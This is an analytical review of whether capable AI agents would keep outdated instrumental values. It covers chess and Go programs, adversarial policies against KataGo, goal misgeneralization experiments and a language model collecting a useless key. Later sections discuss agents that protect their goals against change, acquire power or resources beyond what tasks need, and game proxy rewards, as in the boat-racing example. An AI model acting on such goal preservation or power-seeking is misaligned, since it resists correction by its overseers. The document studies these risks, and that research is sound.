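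When Sandmann and colleagues switched Leela's search back on and gave it enough time, however, it found the winning moves, so caution had not become an end in itself for the whole program. They also ran the search that normally produces Leela's training targets, and it gave the right move an average weight of 93.1%. Training on such positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the sacrifice, but its training had probably never included them.

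The caution is also usually useful. The network's rating was 1670 without its final layer, where much of the overriding takes place, and 2268 with it. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, reducing the network's sensitivity to threats let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles favor bold moves, so reducing caution would probably help less in ordinary games. The researchers ran these causal tests on only one network and don't know exactly how it represents safety.

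### AlphaZero under new rules

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* covers nine variants of chess. In Torpedo chess, a pawn can advance two squares on any move, not only its first. In Pawn-sideways chess, it can also move one square left or right. Pawns are stronger in both variants, so the other pieces are worth fewer pawns.

| Value in pawns | Ordinary chess | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
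| Knight | 3.05 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9.50 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

Trading a queen for seven pawns would be a bad exchange by the values for ordinary chess and a good one by those for Pawn-sideways chess. The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each variant, so the Pawn-sideways network had never learned that a queen was worth nine pawns, and these figures don't show AlphaZero giving up an outdated value. The bridge experts, by contrast, brought their old knowledge with them when they played under new rules.

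The study does give some idea of how misleading the old judgments would have been. In a variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, the new network put 60% of its first-move probability on four pawn moves. The network for ordinary chess gave those four only 13%.

To test whether the old values persist, researchers could give the network trained on ordinary chess the new rules and let it search. The search could include the new moves immediately, but it would still use the old values to evaluate the positions it reached. The program would probably accept the seven pawns if they led to a quick checkmate, but might refuse them if their advantage took longer to appear. Researchers could then continue training the network and measure how quickly the queen's value fell. AI developers, unlike human experts, can retrain from scratch, but this helps only once they know that the rules have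 changed.

### Unusual positions in Go

A program can play the board game Go far better than any person and still lose to an opponent who plays badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

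Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the weakness by training on hand-built positions, repeatedly training against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were versions of the same general type.

KataGo was still playing to win, so this is a failure of cached skill. Its stored judgments work in the positions that skilled players normally reach but fail in some unusual ones. Search didn't prevent the failure, perhaps because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. The attackers were looking for such positions, so their success is little evidence of how often KataGo would go wrong in ordinary games. But it shows that a program can be far better than people on average without having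 learned the exceptions.

### Language models on altered tasks

Language models learn from text in which some versions of a task are much more common than others. For example, 25 plus 36 is 61 in ordinary base 10, but 62 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has only stored the usual procedure will answer 61 even if the question specifies base 9.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared how well models, including GPT-4, did on familiar tasks and on versions with one assumption changed. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, whether or not the researchers asked them to reason step by step. GPT-4 usually passed a check that it understood the changed assumption, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its errors. The models still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, which suggests that they had learned part of a general method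 as well as the familiar version.

These results are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they remain a clear example of how a stored skill can interfere with a new task. They aren't evidence of a cached value, because adding in base 10 by mistake doesn't show that a model values base 10.

More recent work suggests how such interference might happen. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could read the correct answer from a language model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it. In one, from 2024, the model had seen examples with false answers and copied the pattern. In another, from 2026, the model's tendency to agree with the user overrode the correct answer. A model that already contains the right answer may not need more knowledge to avoid the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether this also happens in mathematical reasoning.

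### Games with rules nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap partly to the models exploring poorly and failing to revise wrong hypotheses.

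An earlier program made progress at these games without any stored skill. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe it in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. The program received no training, but it kept a map of the situations it had reached and systematically tried actions it hadn't yet tested. In a preview of the benchmark, it typically solved 30 of 52 levels and did much better than the leading language models of the time.

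By November 2026, language models had caught up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize as verifying scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

Such a rise in eight months is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat familiar procedures, but it doesn't show how they improved. They may have become better at exploring and revising their ideas, or they may have trained on enough similar games to recognize the type. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had come to target earlier versions of the benchmark in their training data. Both explanations could be true, because a model can cache a good way of exploring.

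An unfamiliar game is a different test from an altered version of a familiar one, because a player new to a game has no old rules to give up. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a model can learn new rules, but not that it readily drops outdated ones.

### Getting it right every time

A model may handle a task correctly once and fail on a nearly identical version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants.

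The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Random mistakes alone would explain part of that fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the models had memorized one version of a question and struggled with the others.

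Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs isn't necessarily following a familiar pattern. Some of the other questions come closer to testing whether it is, such as those with instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, which fits the idea that deliberation can correct a stored response but can't easily supply what the model failed to see.

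Stronger models were far more consistent. Each of the top five got every member right in at least 80.5% of the families, compared with 18.6% for the weakest model in the main comparison. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found something similar when two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, each made three attempts to diagnose a set of software faults. The share of faults diagnosed at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol than for Luna. But the share diagnosed on some attempts and missed on others was 7 to 8% for Sol, compared with 32 to 36% for Luna.

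Greater capability thus seems to make models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. It may also make them more reliable at dropping an outdated judgment, though neither study tested that. Testing it would require running each model many times, because a model that drops the judgment in one run may still follow it in the next.

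## Arguments about whether capable AI agents would keep cached values

Whether AI agents would follow outdated judgments more or less as they become more capable is a question that people have mostly argued about, not measured. One argument starts from human experts and has four steps:

1. Experts cache more than novices do.
2. What they cache includes values, not only perceptions and actions.
3. The causes of caching in people also apply to AI agents.
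4. Cached values survive after they stop serving their end.

If all four steps hold, more capable agents should keep more outdated values. The first step is the best supported, as long as it means only that experts have stored more. Chess masters know tens of thousands of patterns, but they also search further ahead than weaker players in difficult positions, so a larger store needn't mean less deliberation.

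### When people come to want a means for its own sake

Chess also gives the second step some support, since strong players can judge within seconds which side is better. But a player can evaluate a position accurately without being attached to anything in it. The argument requires cases in which people keep wanting a means after it stops being useful.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, collected many such cases, in which a motive grows out of an earlier one and then continues without it. He called this *functional autonomy*. A man who went to sea to earn a living later becomes a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when his high standards cost him money. Allport also cited animal experiments, including one in which rats kept taking a long path to a goal for a time after they had learned a shorter one.

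The banker's case resembles an outcome devaluation test, because he still wants to go to sea although his original reason has gone. However, he may have come to enjoy sailing, which would be a new reason to go to sea rather than an outdated judgment about how to make a living. Allport mainly wanted to show that adults acquire new motives, so he didn't need to separate the two explanations.

Allport observed that people tend to like what they do well, and that a student who takes a subject only because it is compulsory may end up absorbed in it for life. But the psychologist William McDougall had objected that if practice turns means into ends, the most practiced skills should be the most motivating, yet people usually walk or get dressed for some other reason. Allport largely conceded this, but replied that the motivation comes from skills a person is still acquiring. Someone learning to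 drive is eager to do it for its own sake, but once driving becomes automatic, it is just a way to get somewhere. He thought art and science keep their appeal because nobody ever perfects them.

On this account, a means becomes less attractive as an end once a person has completely mastered it. The argument from experts requires nearly the opposite, though it might still work for means that a person can never finish acquiring, such as money.

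More recent experiments concern a *medium*, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can exchange for what they want. Hsee and colleagues (2003) found in *Medium Maximization* that adding a medium can change what people choose. In one experiment, described in AcaWiki's summary of the paper, students could work for six minutes to get vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get pistachio, and about three-quarters chose the shorter task. Other students had the same choice, except that the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and got pistachio.

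Hsee and colleagues attribute such results to illusions. The extra 40 points, for example, make the longer task look better than it is. But the students had only just encountered the points, so the effect doesn't depend on practice or expertise. They could also still exchange the points for ice cream. Spiller and Ariely (2018) note that earlier research on such media assumed that their value still depends on what people can use them for. To find out whether people had come to value the points for their own sake, an experimenter would have to make them worthless and see whether anyone still worked for them.

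Neither Allport nor Hsee and colleagues compared experts with novices. Their work makes it plausible that people can overvalue a means, but gives no reason to think that experts do it more than novices.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The third step holds at least in part, because an AI agent uses time and electricity to think. How much an agent relies on its cache also depends on its design. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022) distinguishes *direct* optimizers, which deliberate about the current situation, from *amortized* optimizers, which apply a mapping they learned in training.

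Suppose an agent can rent extra servers, and doing so helped in nearly all its training tasks. It now has to collect data from a slow website, where extra servers make no difference. A direct optimizer with an accurate model of the task compares the results with and without the servers and doesn't rent them. An amortized optimizer gives the kind of answer that worked in similar tasks, so it probably rents them unless its training included enough exceptions.

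More computing power therefore lets a direct optimizer search further, while it lets an amortized one match the solutions in its training data more closely. If those solutions nearly always involved renting servers, a closer match won't help the amortized optimizer recognize the exception.

Millidge expected advanced AI to combine direct optimization with amortization but rely mostly on amortization, as people seem to do unless a problem is new and they have the energy to plan. Millidge doubted that a network with a fixed number of layers could easily perform a powerful search internally, though researchers have since found some look-ahead inside a chess network of this kind. Language models can also reason in writing before they answer, which Millidge already regarded as a basic form of direct optimization. An AI agent may therefore have the same reason as a person to cache a value, and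 may still be able to work it out again.

### Why a cached value might deepen

Supporters of *shard theory* doubt that a capable agent would treat its learned values as shortcuts to be checked. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory to explain human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes their view that values form when rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to those rewards. For instance, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

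On this view, past rewards shaped what the person cares about, which now includes friendship, so the person doesn't see the friend in order to get the reward. Millidge connects the theory with amortized agents, which repeat and generalize behavior that led to reward in the past but don't calculate how to get more reward. If training had often rewarded an AI agent after it obtained computing power, the agent could acquire a drive to obtain it and have no further goal to check that drive against. More training of the same kind would strengthen the drive.

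However, the theory does not imply that every learned drive spreads to every situation. A drive active only in certain contexts may have no effect where computing power is useless, if the agent can distinguish that situation from the ones that activate the drive. ErisApprentice (2024) also objects in *Shard Theory* that the theory leaves out top-down influences on how people learn values. For example, someone who decides to become a vegetarian may change how they feel about many foods at once, without a separate reward for each.

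A second argument for deepening is that capable agents would protect their current values. An agent can expect to get less of what it wants now if it stops wanting it, so it has a reason to resist the change. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists preserving one's goals among the instrumental goals that writers on AI risk expect in advanced systems. A more capable agent would presumably be better at foreseeing and preventing changes to its values.

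An agent's reason to protect its goals applies only to ends. If an agent wants computing power only to finish a task, then once more power stops helping, it will do the task better by dropping its cached judgment that computing power is valuable. Protecting its goals therefore gives it a reason to drop the judgment. The argument from goal protection works only after the means has become an end, so it depends on shard theory or some other account of how that happens. If one of these accounts is right, goal protection could explain why the new end lasts.

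### Why a capable agent might shed it

An agent that understands why a means is useful can work out when it isn't, and a more capable agent should do so more accurately. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI risk, makes a similar assumption in *Value systematization*. He calls things with only instrumental value "strategies" and expects that an agent will typically discard them when they are no longer useful.

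Ngo mainly discusses a more radical kind of change, *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian who cares about everyone's welfare, and conclude that honesty matters only when it increases welfare. This person might then start to lie when lying seems useful.

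One pressure in this process favors simple values, because they give clear answers in more situations. The other, which Ngo calls conservatism, favors keeping existing values. An agent that valued computing power, reliable data and good tools might decide that all three matter only because they help it do its work. It would then stop seeking more computing power when its work didn't require it.

Systematization can also turn a means into an end. Ngo worries that an AI agent that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might combine them into "gaining power over the world". The agent would then have more reason to acquire resources that its task didn't need. Ngo also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which values become narrower. Suppose an agent values resources in general and then trains in an environment where money is the only resource. If wanting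 money is simpler and earns as much reward, the agent may keep that value and lose the broader one.

Systematization therefore gives a reason to expect agents to change their narrow values, but not to shed them in particular. The outcome depends on which broad value best combines simplicity with fit to what the agent already cares about. Ngo himself considers the idea very speculative. His examples come mainly from human morality, where he thinks the urge to systematize is unusually strong. By contrast, people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food.

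One commenter on the essay asked why an agent that cares about several things would replace those values with a broader one. The commenter suggested that the agent could instead use the broader value as a quick guide and occasionally check that it still served the original ones. People lose track of which values are means and which are ends, the commenter argued, but an ideal agent would not. Ngo agreed that human forgetfulness is probably part of the explanation, but thought a larger part was that the original values are often unclear. Someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to choose between them until they have a broader principle.

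Another commenter pointed out that an agent can deal with such a conflict by adding an exception, and that experts' rules tend to become more detailed this way. This seems closer to how strong chess players learn when to give up a queen, and an AI agent could shed a cached value the same way.

### Larger caches and better overrides

Capability may increase both what an agent has stored and its ability to override it. Chess players fit this view fairly well, since grandmasters know the most patterns but were also the best at considering alternatives to a familiar checkmate. The chess program Leela does too, since its network sometimes rated a cautious move above a winning sacrifice until search corrected the rating.

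Some invented figures show why people who hold this view might still disagree about whether outdated values become a bigger problem.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outdated values | 10 | 100 |
| Share of outdated values it overrides | 50% | 90% |
| Outdated values it still follows | 5 | 10 |

The stronger agent is much less likely to follow any particular outdated value, which counts as shedding, but it has stored so many more outdated values that it follows twice as many in total.

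Better overrides also require a way to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and evaluate them with a learned estimator, which can reject a bad target before the agent pursues it. But the estimator has to predict whether and how the agent could reach the target, so it must also work in unfamiliar situations. If it learned from the same experience as the rest of the agent, it may be wrong in the same situations.

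### When the reward already includes the means

An override works only if the agent checks its judgment against the right final goal, and Marklund and colleagues show how that goal can be wrong. In their three-state example, an agent receives an average reward of about 0.97 per step if it completes the intended loop from the start state across the stepping stone to the goal state and back.

The stepping stone is unpleasant but valuable. Reaching it takes 100 steps on average, and each of those steps earns nothing when the long-run average is 0.97. An agent already on the stepping stone is therefore about 97 points better off than one at the start. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward that mixes up what a state pays with what it is worth:

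learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of conflation, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Adding a constant or rescaling the whole formula doesn't change which behavior is best. If we set the value of the start to zero, their formulas give these results.

| β | Learned reward on the stepping stone | Average learned reward from the loop | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
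| 0% | −1.00 | 0.97 | Completes the loop |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | Completes the loop |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 | Completes the loop |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stays on the stepping stone |
| 10% | 8.81 | 1.07 | Stays on the stepping stone |

The change comes at just over 2%. Beyond that point, the agent's true reward is the worst possible.

Learning a reward from human choices can produce far more conflation than this. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person who compares short clips of behavior, judging each by both the reward in it and how promising its final state looks. A common learning method assumes that the person considers only the reward in the clip. If each clip contains a single move and both start from the same state, then with enough comparisons the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward, so β in the formula is 100%. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward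 and value.

Greater capability doesn't help this agent. If it recalculates what to do, it gets the same answer, because its learned reward is highest on the stepping stone. A better planner would find its way there more reliably. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolution may similarly have given humans a liking for food and play because both indirectly helped our ancestors reproduce. People who learn this don't usually stop enjoying food.

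Rewarding a means to a goal can cause trouble, but it doesn't always. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course went in circles hitting the same ones. But Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which behavior is best. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. Their example is good evidence that slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous under certain conditions, but not that it usually is.

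### Experiments on the goals that agents learn

Experiments could test the fourth step, that cached values outlast their usefulness, more directly than the others. The nearest line of research began with *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from cases where the agent's skill breaks down. Their examples, now mainly of historical interest, established that training can give an agent an unintended goal, which is different from a sound judgment that later becomes outdated.

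*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduced the problem by having an adversary repeatedly choose training situations where the agent's regret is high. *Regret* is the difference between the best result the agent could have achieved and the one it achieved. These situations include ones where the intended goal and a convenient substitute lead to different actions, so the agent has a reason to learn the difference. This fits the evidence that people's skills stay flexible when they practice with exceptions.

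Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an old goal survives training on a new one. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Afterward, they tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

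The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular of two objects about 90% of the time, even for pairs the researchers hadn't used to calculate the scores. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of their first goal, including features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

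Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the goal's features until their total is high enough, then stops. The table shows a simplified version with invented figures. In this version, an object needs a total of 2 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
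| After further training on a red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent already values red, so it needs to learn only a little about diamonds. Nothing lowers the value it places on crosses, and it ends up valuing the red cross more than its current goal. In the real agents, shape usually mattered more than color. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices nearly as well, so the order probably had only a modest effect overall.

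This is good evidence that learned goals can persist through later training. But the agents in this comparison never saw the old object during the second stage unless it was also the new goal, so they had no chance to learn that it no longer earned reward. Training had also rewarded the old goal directly, and it wasn't a means to anything else. Every stage lasted 3 million steps and every agent had the same kind of network, so the results can't show whether longer training or greater capability makes old goals more persistent.

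The behavior of one language model is a closer parallel to a cached instrumental value. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid described in text. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

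Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task it was given didn't always override this association. If so, the model was applying a stored judgment about a means where the means had no use. However, the instructions explained what keys and doors do, which may have led the model to treat the key as important. About 97% of the model's moves in the grid without a door were also optimal, so the 75% describes a small part of its behavior. The researchers tested only one model, so they couldn't tell whether a stronger one would ignore the key more often.

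*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares models of different capability, though it measures their stated preferences, not their actions. It describes 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a starting state with a 70% chance of the good outcome should be worth 7. A model that values the states this way is treating them as means to the outcomes. More capable models came closer to this pattern.

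The result slightly favors the view that capable agents would shed cached values, since a model that tracks which outcomes a means leads to should value the means less when it no longer leads to them. A more direct test would tell models that the 70% had dropped to 20%, then check whether they still preferred that state and acted on the preference. Researchers could repeat the test with models of different capability, and with the same model at different points in its training.
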